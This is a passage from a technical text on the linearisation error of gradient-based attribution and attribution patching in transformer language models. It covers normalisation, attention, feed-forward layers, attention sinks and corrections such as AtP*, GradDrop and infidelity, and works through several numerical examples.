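The true effect so far has been a change in one number, such as a logit. For a shift in the whole predicted distribution, the usual measure is the KL divergence. For an original distribution $p$ and a changed distribution $p'$, it is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

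The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. It therefore has a minimum at the original input, and because it is smooth, its gradient there is zero. Its derivative with respect to the changed logit $i$ is $p'_i - p_i$, which is zero when nothing has changed. A first-order estimate of the KL divergence would therefore give every token a score of zero.

The first informative term is therefore the second-order one. Liu and colleagues derive its Hessian for Fisher Scope from the chain rule for second derivatives:

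$$\nabla^2_{x_t} D = J_t^\top \big(\nabla^2_y D\big) J_t + \sum_k \frac{\partial D}{\partial y_k}\, \nabla^2_{x_t} y_k.$$

The last sum, the network-curvature part, vanishes at the original input. This leaves Fisher Scope's $J_t^\top F J_t$, which requires only first derivatives of the network to compute.

Liu and colleagues then average over small random displacements of length $\varepsilon$ with no preferred direction. To leading order, the expected divergence is

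$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2d} \sum_i \lambda_i \,\| u_i^\top J_t \|_2^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the embedding and $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $F$. Fisher Scope keeps only the term with the largest eigenvalue.

This Hessian is exact only at the starting point, so the resulting estimate can be far off after a large step, as the saturated example shows. Suppose a model chooses between two words whose logits differ by $4\,\sigma(s)$. Moving $s$ from 4 to 0 lowers the probability of the favoured word from 0.981 to 0.881, a KL divergence of 0.0702. The quadratic formula with the exact Hessian predicts 0.00076, which is too small by a factor of about 93.

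Most of that shortfall comes from linearising the network. The Jacobian predicts that the logit difference will fall by 0.283, but it actually falls by 1.928, and the formula squares the change. Using the true change in the same formula raises the estimate to 0.0352. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the softmax becomes more sensitive as the prediction becomes less certain, while the formula holds the sensitivity at its starting value. Pramanik and colleagues avoid both approximations in the KL part of their token score by masking each token and running the network again, which takes one forward pass per token.

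## Which parts of a transformer cause the error

Linearisation error comes from the normalisation layers, the softmax inside attention, the activation functions in the feed-forward layers and, when the output is a probability, the final softmax. In the usual design, a changed embedding passes through a normalisation layer, attention, a second normalisation layer and a feed-forward layer, and this cycle repeats many times. Much of a transformer is linear and causes no linearisation error of its own. The matrices that compute queries, keys and values pass on a displacement in exact proportion, as does the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

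The measurements in this section are of internal activations, but the algebra also applies to input embeddings. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) carried out what they call the first systematic study of attribution patching. They used pairs of prompts, such as one about Barcelona that should be completed with "Spain" and one about Beijing that should be completed with "China". For each component at each position, they compared the first-order estimate with the true effect of replacing the component's value with its value from the other prompt. A component was either a single neuron or the query, key, value or output vector of an attention head. The models were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

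Measuring effects by patching takes a forward pass for each component, and a 1,024-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank components by their first-order estimates and patch only the highest-ranked ones. This exposes false positives, so their study focuses on false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimate.

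### Normalisation

The common variant RMSNorm takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and divides it by its root-mean-square size:

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \epsilon}}.$$

The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The constant $\epsilon$, for example $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which doesn't affect the argument below.

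Apart from the tiny $\epsilon$, the output depends only on the direction of $x$. Doubling the vector changes nothing. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the consequence for the gradient. If $h(cx) = c^k h(x)$ for every positive $c$, then differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$x^\top \nabla h(x) = k\,h(x).$$

A scale-invariant function is homogeneous of degree $k = 0$, so the product of its gradient with its input is zero. The first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the input is the negative of this product, so it is also zero. If a network used a token's embedding only after normalising it, input times gradient would be zero for that token, however much the prediction depended on the token.

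Residual connections stop this from happening in full. The first attention layer does read the embedding only in normalised form, provided that the model adds no position vector. Everything the token contributes through that layer is therefore missing from the product $g_t^\top x_t$. But the embedding also continues along the residual stream without normalisation. The next normalisation layer acts on $r = x_t + b$, where $b$ is what earlier layers have added at that position. Scale invariance now holds for the sum, so $\nabla h(r)^\top r = 0$ and

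$$\nabla h(r)^\top x_t = -\nabla h(r)^\top b.$$

The product with the embedding stays close to zero while $b$ is small, but it can take any value once $b$ is as large as the embedding. The cancellation is exact in the first layer and approximate in later layers.

Gradient norms have a different problem, because halving the input to a scale-invariant function doubles its gradient. If two tokens' embeddings point in the same direction, the token with the shorter embedding gets the larger gradient through the first attention layer, even though that layer receives the same normalised vector from both.

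Replacing a token changes both the direction and the length of the vector. Kramár and colleagues analyse this case with a toy model that only scales its input to length one. Its derivative is a projection that discards any change along the original vector. Suppose the original is $(1, 0)$ and the replacement is $(0, 1)$. The true output is $(0, 1)$, but the linear prediction is $(1, 1)$, because the projection keeps the increase in the second coordinate and discards the decrease in the first.

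Their co-author Neel Nanda had earlier suggested treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. This gives the exact answer in the example. In the toy model it helps whenever the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. For smaller angles it often makes the estimate worse. Kramár and colleagues expect it to help with patches to the whole residual stream but not with patches to single heads and neurons, which change the stream only slightly. They did not test this. Replacing an input token changes the whole stream at its position in the first layer.

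Zeroing the embedding is the hardest case. Take a vector of root-mean-square size 1, with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, and shrink it to a fraction $s$ of its length. The normalised vector then has size

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

When the vector has gone 99% of the way to zero, its normalised version still has 95% of its original size. The slope is greatest at zero, where it is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 316, and the curvature along the path peaks just before that, at $s = \sqrt{\epsilon}/2 \approx 0.0016$. Both are negligible at the starting point, so the first-order estimate of the change is −0.00001 and the half-Hessian term adds only −0.000015, while the true change is −1. The gradient at the zeroed end would predict −316. Holding the denominator constant predicts −1, which is correct for this step.

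### Attention

An attention head computes each token's relevance score from the current position's query and that token's key, and the vectors it averages are the tokens' value vectors. Suppose only the key of token $t$ changes. Write $s$ for its score and $R$ for the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + R} = \sigma(s - \log R),$$

which is the saturating sigmoid of the earlier example. If $v$ is the token's value vector and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the others, the head's output is $a v + (1-a)\bar v$. A key change that moves the score to $s'$ and the weight to $a'$ has the true and estimated effects

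$$(a' - a)(v - \bar v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a(1-a)(s' - s)(v - \bar v).$$

The error depends on where the weight starts and which way it moves.

| Weight before | Change in score | Estimated change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −6 | −0.059 | −0.793 |
| 0.50 | −6 | −1.5 | −0.498 |
| 0.01 | −6 | −0.059 | −0.010 |
| 0.01 | +6 | +0.059 | +0.793 |

The gradient understates the effect when the weight leaves the flat part at either end of the curve. It overstates the effect when the weight starts on the steep part or when a small weight shrinks further. In the second and third rows, it predicts a negative weight, which is impossible.

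With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is linear in the value vector $v$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing $v$. The value vector alone therefore causes none of this error. Changing an input token alters both its key and its value, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on a token and copies its content still produces a large gradient for that token.

When attention is saturated, the gradient understates the effect of a token that directs attention to another position. This happens in induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. An earlier layer adds information about the preceding word to each position, and the induction head matches the current word against that information, through the key, to find the word that followed it last time. Suppose the head gives this word a weight of 0.99, and copying it raises a logit by 5 relative to attending elsewhere.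 If replacing the preceding word lowers the attention score by 6, the logit falls by 3.96, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.30. The explanation therefore gives almost all the attribution to the copied word and very little to the word that allowed the head to find it.

For queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues compute the softmax exactly and linearise only what comes after it. They multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. For a query, they compute the new weights from the other prompt's query and the original prompt's keys. Doing the same for each key separately would take on the order of $T^3$ operations per head for $T$ tokens. But when one key changes, the other tokens' weights keep their relative proportions, so a sigmoid formula gives the changed key's new weight, and that weight determines the rest. This reduces the number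 of operations to the order of $T^2$. The corrections for queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

In Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. Most of the improvement in ranking attention components came from recomputing the softmax. This correction suits a query or key because each feeds directly into a single softmax. An input token affects queries and keys in every layer, so computing the softmax exactly in the first layer would still leave the later ones linearised. How softmax redistributes attention also biases gradient estimates, a problem that Zhang and Wang credit the work behind a method called GIM with identifying.

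### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must assign all its attention even when no token is relevant, and much of it often goes to attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists initial tokens and strong delimiters as typical sinks in language models. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues (2023) with documenting sinks in models such as LLaMA. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the first token acts as a "no-op" that absorbs surplus attention. Sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), so the attention they receive adds little to the output.

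An attention sink can have a large gradient even if its value vector is close to zero. In that case the head's output is roughly $(1-a)\bar v$, where $a$ is the sink's attention weight and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The derivative with respect to the sink's attention score is $-a(1-a)\bar v$. The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.16 for a sink with $a = 0.8$, but about 0.02 for an ordinary token with a weight of 0.02. Changing the sink's key changes how much attention is left for all the other tokens, so the sink's attribution score can exceed that of any content word.

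Such a score may still accurately reflect the effect of removing the token. Masking this sink would multiply the remaining attention weights by five, which could change the prediction considerably. But the score does not show that the model was using the token's meaning.

Sinks also leave less attention for later tokens, which lowers their scores and so raises the relative scores of early tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks help the model by making it less sensitive to changes in individual tokens. It also links stronger sinks to larger models and longer training contexts.

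Liu and colleagues provide the direct evidence on input tokens. They found that Temperature Scope gave early tokens raised scores when LLaMA-3.2 continued a random walk, and they attribute this to attention sinks. The effect was much stronger when they shrank all the embeddings to about 1% of their normal size, a point on the Integrated Gradients path. The gradients became large and concentrated on the earliest positions, falling off roughly exponentially along the context.

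Liu and colleagues also attribute this to sinks, but normalisation probably contributes to the size of the gradients. Shrinking the input of a scale-invariant function to a hundredth of its length makes the gradient a hundred times larger. Their experiment does not separate the two causes.

Sinks can occur away from the start of the text. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* finds them in the translation model NLLB-200 at language tags and punctuation marks, wherever these occur. Dropping only the first token from a ranking would leave such sinks in.

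### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer multiplies its normalised input by a matrix to get each neuron's pre-activation, $z$. It then applies an activation function to each $z$ and maps the results back to the residual stream. A common activation function is GELU, defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU is close to zero for strongly negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$.

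Suppose changing a token switches a neuron on by moving $z$ from −3 to 2. The neuron's output rises by 1.96, but the first-order estimate is −0.06, which has the wrong sign because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −3. Now suppose the change switches the neuron off by moving $z$ from 2 to −3. The output falls by 1.96, but the estimate is −5.43, because it extends the slope at 2 past the point where the curve flattens. When a token is removed, the first-order estimate therefore leaves out the effect of neurons that the removal switches on and overstates the effect of those it switches off.

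Many recent models use gated layers, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. One of them, the gate input $p$, first passes through SiLU, a function shaped much like GELU. When $p$ is large and positive, the product is approximately $pq$, where $q$ is the other number. This is homogeneous of degree two, so by Euler's theorem the first-order estimate for setting both $p$ and $q$ to zero is $-2pq$, twice the true change. When the gate starts closed, with $p$ well below zero, the estimate understates the change instead. If $p$ goes from −5 to 3 while $q$ goes from 0 to 2, the product rises by 5.7, but the estimate is −0.07.

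The factor of two applies to shrinking the layer's normalised input. Shrinking the residual stream itself leaves that input almost unchanged until the stream is close to zero.

Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring each neuron after its activation function, because the computation from there to the output is closer to linear. For connections into a feed-forward layer, they suggest estimating the change in the pre-activation linearly and then computing the activation function exactly, as with the attention softmax.

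Zhang and Wang report a similar contrast. Their second-derivative correction removed 56–67% of the error for neurons measured before the activation function, but only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. They take this as a sign that the estimates after the activation function were nearly linear. The percentages don't confirm this, because they measure the share of the error removed, not the size of the error. The shape of the activation function also doesn't determine the error in the model's output, since Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between a neuron's own curvature and the curvature of the output.

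### Cancellation between paths

Residual connections are linear, but they let a change skip all the later layers or pass through any subset of them on its way to the output. Kramár and colleagues write the gradient at a component as a sum with one term for each subset. These terms can nearly cancel, especially when later layers compensate for an earlier change, and a small error in one term is then large relative to the total.

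Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 10 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −9, so the true total is 1. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$. The estimated total is too small by a factor of ten, even though neither path has an error above 10%.

Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. Each pass gives an estimate for every component. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates and multiplies the average by $L/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers, to make up for the pass that blocks the component's own layer.

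Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 passes gives 0.1. The GradDrop score is $(10 + 22 \times 0.1)/23 = 0.53$. This is five times the original estimate, so the component moves up the list of candidates for real patching. The score is only about half the true effect and has no sign, so GradDrop is a screening tool and not a corrected estimate of the effect. It takes $L$ backward passes, or about half that many if the software reuses intermediate results.

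Kramár and colleagues looked for evidence of cancellation by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio above 1 means that other paths undo part of the direct effect. The most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The two high ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so this measure cannot show whether its indirect paths cancelled.

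An input embedding passes through every layer of the model, so its gradient sums over more paths than the gradient of any later component. GradDrop could in principle be applied to input embeddings too, but the experiments covered only neurons and attention components.

### The results for AtP\*

AtP\* combines the recomputed softmax with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, counting the real patches used to verify them. Plain attribution patching needed clearly fewer than methods that patch random or fixed groups of components, and AtP\* needed fewer still. The gradient methods did only somewhat worse when the original prompt and the source of the replacement activations were two unrelated passages of ordinary text.

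GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompt pairs. They used 120 pairs for identifying who receives an object and 100 for choosing between "a" and "an". Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so averaging already removes much of it. For averages over many pairs, they recommend recomputing the softmax without GradDrop for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons. AtP\* did noticeably worse on the first task when they reversed the intervention, inserting original activations into the run on the other prompt. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.

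The AtP\* paper also includes a check for components that the method still misses. In a demonstration, the researchers set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components and patched random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of subsets with and without it. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a confidence level of up to 99.9%. The check assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive.

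These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues state that they provide no evidence on how closely the estimated magnitudes match the true ones, so the study does not measure the size of the linearisation error. They also expect gradient estimates to work best for small components and are less sure about whole layers, because a larger change can trigger more of the network's nonlinearity. An input embedding is the entire residual stream at its position before the first layer, so success with single neurons is weak evidence that the same estimates work for input tokens.

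### The final softmax

After the last normalisation layer, the logits are linear in the hidden state, so this final step adds no linearisation error to an explanation of a logit or of the difference between two logits. It does add error to an explanation of a probability or a log-probability, because the softmax is nonlinear.

Suppose a model chooses between two words and gives the favoured one a probability of 0.99. Removing a token lowers the difference between their logits by 6, and the gradient predicts this change exactly.

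| Output explained | First-order estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | −6 |
| Log-probability | −0.060 | −1.614 |
| Probability | −0.059 | −0.793 |

When the output is a log-probability, the error from the final log-softmax is always in the same direction. The log-probability is the target's logit minus $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, a convex function whose graph lies on or above its tangents. For any given change in the logits, the linear estimate of the change in log-probability is therefore at least as high as the true change, so it understates falls and overstates rises. Errors from earlier layers can add to this one or offset it.

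The gradient of the log-probability of word $w$ is

$$\nabla \log p_w = (1 - p_w)\Big(\nabla z_w - \sum_{j \neq w} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_w} \nabla z_j\Big).$$

The factor $1 - p_w$ is the same for every input token, so it does not affect their ranking within a prompt. But it shrinks all the scores when $p_w$ is close to 1, which makes them hard to compare between prompts. The sum weights each competing word by its current probability, so a word that is very unlikely now has almost no weight in the gradient, even if removing an input token would make it the most probable word.

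Kramár and colleagues used log-probability as their main output. They note that the logit difference might favour attribution patching because it is linear in the logits, but that it depends on the competing word chosen, which can be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. In a brief comparison on Pythia-12B, they found little sign that the choice of output changed how well AtP\* ranked components.

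## Measuring the error against real ablations

The structure of a transformer shows where linearisation error can arise and often whether the first-order estimate will be too high or too low, but measuring the error for a given token requires an ablation. Because each ablation takes a forward pass, researchers tend to ablate a sample of tokens or components and use the errors in that sample to judge the remaining estimates.

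### The direct procedure

For input tokens, the measurement has six steps.

1. Choose the output $f$. A logit difference leaves out the final softmax, while a log-probability includes it.
2. Choose the intervention and write down its displacement $\delta_t$ for each token. Masking a token in attention has no displacement, so the estimate has to use the derivative with respect to the mask.
3. Run the network on the original input, record $f$, and obtain the gradient $g_t$ for every token from one backward pass.
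4. Compute each first-order estimate, $g_t^\top \delta_t$.
5. Change one token, run the network again and record the change in $f$, which is the true effect. Restore the token and repeat for the next one.
6. Subtract each estimate from the matching true effect.

The procedure for an internal activation is the same, except that $\delta$ is usually the difference between its values on two prompts.

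A coding mistake can look like linearisation error, but multiplying every displacement by 0.01 helps tell them apart. At that scale, the true effect divided by the estimate should be close to 1, and halving the step should roughly halve the ratio's distance from 1. If not, the gradient and the ablation probably describe different interventions. The check needs good numerical precision, because a small step may change the output by less than the rounding error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic and rechecked the results with a 64-bit final step.

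### Summary statistics

The procedure gives one error per token, and most papers reduce these errors to a single statistic. Suppose ablating five tokens changes the output by −4, −2, −1, −0.2 and 0.2. The table compares three sets of estimates for these effects. Relative error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects, and the slope is that of the least-squares line predicting true effects from estimates.

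| Estimates | Mean absolute error | Relative error | Correct signs | Slope | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All half the true effect | 0.74 | 50% | 5 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All too high by 0.3 | 0.30 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First is −0.4, the rest exact | 0.72 | 49% | 5 of 5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Absolute and relative error barely distinguish an estimate that halves every token's effect from one that gets a single token badly wrong. Relative error allows comparisons between prompts whose effects differ in scale. But if it is computed separately for each token, a token with almost no true effect can have a very large relative error of no practical importance.

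Correlation is perfect in the first two rows because a constant factor or offset doesn't change it. The slope shows the factor of two but not the offset. Sign agreement detects the offset only because one effect was small enough to change sign, and it counts that token as much as the token with the largest effect.

In the third row, the only wrong estimate is ten times too small, even though the slope is below 1, which suggests that the estimates are too large. The slope reliably shows whether estimates are too large or too small only when the points lie close to the line.

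Rank correlation is unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order. It also depends on every position in the ranking, so in a long prompt the order of hundreds of unimportant tokens can outweigh a mistake at the top.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a rank correlation that covers sets of tokens, the linear datamodeling score. They ablate random sets of sources, which may be tokens or longer passages, and record the probability of the model's original response after each ablation. The predicted value for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. If $v_t$ is 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes, and $\tau_t$ is its score, then

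$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(v^{(1)}), \dots, p(v^{(m)})\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_t \tau_t v^{(1)}_t, \dots, \sum_t \tau_t v^{(m)}_t\big\}\Big),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of the response and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Because it ablates several sources together, this score can expose interactions that single ablations miss. It can also be perfect when the linearisation error is large. If the output is $4\,\sigma(s)$ and each token adds a fixed amount to $s$, the gradient scores are proportional to those amounts and put every ablation in the right order, even where saturation makes them far too small. Benchmarks like that of Liu and colleagues, which ablate only the highest-scored tokens, likewise test an ordering and not the size of the estimates.

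### The interpolation sweep

An interpolation sweep shows where along the path the error arises, whereas a single ablation gives only the error at the end. The sweep runs the network with a fraction $u$ of the displacement applied, for several values of $u$ between 0 and 1. The change in output is then plotted against $u$ and compared with the straight line $u\, g_t^\top \delta$. Both start at zero with the same slope, and the gap between them at $u = 1$ is the linearisation error.

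The earlier toy functions show the main forms of the error. The first pair of columns below covers removing a token from the saturated function $4\,\sigma(s)$, which moves $s$ from 4 to 0. The second pair covers moving $s$ from 0 to 4. The last pair covers zeroing the embedding $(3, 4)$ under $f = \max(3a + 4b,\ 20)$.

| $u$ | 4 to 0: output change | Line | 0 to 4: output change | Line | Kink: output change | Line |
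|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −5 | −6.25 |
| 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.14 | 1.52 | 2.00 | −5 | −12.50 |
| 0.75 | −1.00 | −0.21 | 1.81 | 3.00 | −5 | −18.75 |
| 1.00 | −1.93 | −0.28 | 1.93 | 4.00 | −5 | −25.00 |

A curve that starts nearly flat and then steepens indicates saturation at the original input, and the line understates the effect. A curve that starts steeply and levels off indicates overshoot, because the line keeps its initial slope after the curve has flattened. A kink appears as a corner. In the last example, the output follows the line exactly until $u = 0.2$ and then stops changing, so an experimenter needs closely spaced points to tell the corner from a smooth bend. A curve may also leave the line and return to it, in which case the estimate is correct only by chance.

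Dividing the gap by $u^2$ shows whether the curvature is constant along the path. For very small $u$, the quotient approaches the half-Hessian term, which is −0.545 in the first example. It is −1.05 at $u = 0.5$ and −1.65 at $u = 1$, so the curvature is stronger further along the path than at the start.

Evenly spaced points can miss the part of the path where the output changes most. In the earlier example of zeroing a vector ahead of a normalisation layer, almost all the change came in the last 1% of the path. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would show a flat line and then a sudden drop, with no points on the drop itself. For input tokens, the intermediate points also do not correspond to any text, because half of a word's embedding is not the embedding of a word. These points help to explain the error, but only the output at the endpoint shows the effect of the ablation.

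### Edges and attention heads

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of this kind for internal activations in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They studied edges, where an edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. They tested a four-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers that completes the documentation of Python functions. They replaced each edge's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt and compared the measured effects with the first-order estimates, averaged over a set of prompt pairs.

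The estimates correlated weakly with the true effects, accounting for 27% of their variance ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took this slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The main finding is that the estimates often differ from the true effects on particular edges, although the two vary by almost the same amount overall. The slope of 0.531 for predicting the true effect from the estimate does not show that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects. In ordinary least squares, that slope multiplied by the slope for predicting the estimate from the true effect equals $R^2$, which is 0.27 here. The second slope is therefore $0.27/0.531$, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that the estimates are half as large as the true effects. Both slopes are low because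 the points are widely scattered.

Syed and colleagues then ran an interpolation sweep on the edge with the largest estimate. Corrupting this edge raised the logit difference slightly, but by much less than estimated. The curve was steep at first and then flatter, which is the overshoot pattern. The curves for other outlying edges had the same shape. The researchers chose these edges because the estimates for them were too large, so the sweeps do not show that overshoot is typical of the model.

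The estimates were poor but still useful for ranking edges. On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered a known circuit (the set of components responsible for a behaviour) better than a slower method based on real patching.

Later work has covered larger models and more tasks. Kramár and colleagues tested only rankings, but Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of the true effects. This error was 15–22% for identifying who receives an object, 7–44% for producing a number greater than one in the prompt, and 42–69% for completing facts. The models ranged from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and errors were not consistently smaller in the larger ones. Zhang and Wang swapped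 names in the first task but inserted a random token in the others, so the kind of replacement may explain part of the difference between tasks.

Linearisation error may not account for all of the gap on the factual task either. The average gradient along the path must approach the true effect as the steps become finer. For Pythia-410M on facts, however, averaging over ten steps reduced the error only from 69% to 64%, and a different method that adds curvature at five points also left an error of 64%. On the object task in GPT-2, both methods reduced the error to about 3%. On the factual task, the two methods approximate the same integral and agree with each other but not with the measurement, so a likely explanation is that the measured intervention differs from the one in the calculation.

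Zhang and Wang also compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The highest value came from Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the top-five error was 52%, so even the best-ranked estimates had large errors in size.

A good overall ranking can also misplace an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small, which ranked it 27th. A reliability score based on second derivatives flagged this head as suspect.

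### Reasoning tokens

Few published studies appear to compare gradient estimates with single-token ablation in language models. One of the closest is *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning to decide which to prune. Its "necessity" score estimates how much the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if a token's vectors in the residual stream were replaced with zeros. These vectors are internal activations, but each belongs to one token's position.

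Zhao and colleagues ran an interpolation sweep on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using eight chains of reasoning about school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They multiplied the residual vector $h$ by $1 - \varepsilon$ at one token and one layer at a time, and measured the fall $D(\varepsilon)$ in the answer's log-probability. The first-order estimate of $D(\varepsilon)$ is $\varepsilon a$, where $a$ is the dot product of the gradient with $h$. If the network were linear along the path, $D(\varepsilon)/a$ would equal $\varepsilon$. The median ratio stayed within roughly 10% of $\varepsilon$.

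This is encouraging, but a median can hide large errors. Ratios of 0.2, 1 and 5 at $\varepsilon = 1$ would have a median of 1, matching the linear prediction, even though two of the three estimates are wrong by a factor of five. The sweep also included only the quarter of token-layer combinations with the largest true effects in each chain, so it left out false positives, where the estimate is large but the ablation has little effect.

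Changing one layer at a time is also milder than removing the token. Later positions can still read the token's information from the layers before the change, and later layers write new information at the token's position. An input ablation removes the information before any layer can use it. The sweep therefore supports first-order estimates for the typical active vector in one small model, but not for removing an input token.

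Zhao and colleagues made a second comparison, between the tokens their first-order scores selected and those that the exact interventions selected.

| Score | Agreement on top 30% | Agreement on top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

"Sufficiency" is the gain in the answer's log-probability when a token's vector is inserted into a run without the reasoning. For necessity, 28% of the tokens that the estimate placed in the top 30% did not belong there. Linearisation error may not explain all of these errors, because the first-order scores also combine each layer's separate estimate using weights that are not in the exact definition.

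Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, made a related comparison using Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream at every position to make the model's predictions match those for a prompt with or without a suggestion from the user. They then scored each position's edit with Integrated Gradients and removed selected edits one at a time to measure their effects. The median Spearman correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the length of the edit as the score gave 0.36 and 0.53.

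Each of these correlations uses ten edits per text, the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. Combining the highest-scoring edits with random ones tends to make the correlation higher than it would be among edits with similar scores. Integrated Gradients scales all the edits up together along its path, while the ablation removes one edit and keeps the others, so interactions between edits can make the two measures differ even when the integral is accurate.

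*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies input times gradient and occlusion to six language models and seven prompts. Occlusion masks or replaces tokens and measures the resulting change. The paper compares the methods using common evaluation metrics, which can show which method scores better but do not measure the linearisation error.

### Infidelity

The direct procedure tests one displacement per token, although an explanation may have to cover many possible changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure for any chosen distribution of perturbations. Let $\delta$ be a random displacement of the input $x$, let $\Delta(\delta)$ be its true effect, and let $\Phi$ be an explanation with one number per input coordinate. The infidelity of $\Phi$ is the expected squared gap between the predicted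 and the actual change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\Phi^\top \delta - \Delta(\delta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Yeh and colleagues write the perturbation with the opposite sign, which does not change the square. When $\Phi$ is the gradient $g$, the expression in the inner brackets is the negative of the linearisation error, so the gradient's infidelity is its mean squared linearisation error.

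The distribution also determines the best linear explanation. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Phi$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]\,\Phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\Delta(\delta)\big].$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the true effects on the displacements, with no intercept. If the matrix on the left is invertible, the solution is unique. Replacing $\Delta(\delta)$ with $g^\top\delta + E(\delta)$, where $E(\delta)$ is the linearisation error, gives

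$$\Phi^* = g + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,E(\delta)\big].$$

The second term is the correction to the gradient. If every displacement shrinks by a factor $\varepsilon$, the matrix shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. In a smooth network $E(\delta)$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2$, so $\delta\,E(\delta)$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^3$. The correction therefore vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and the gradient becomes the best explanation. Yeh and colleagues prove this limit for perturbations of one coordinate at a time.

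For larger steps, the best slope can be very different from the gradient. In the saturated function $4\,\sigma(s)$ at $s = 4$, the gradient is 0.071. The correct slope is 0.074 for a step of −0.1, and 0.118, 0.202 and 0.482 for steps of −1, −2 and −4. When a single slope is fitted to both large and small steps, the large ones dominate the fit because each step counts in proportion to its squared length.

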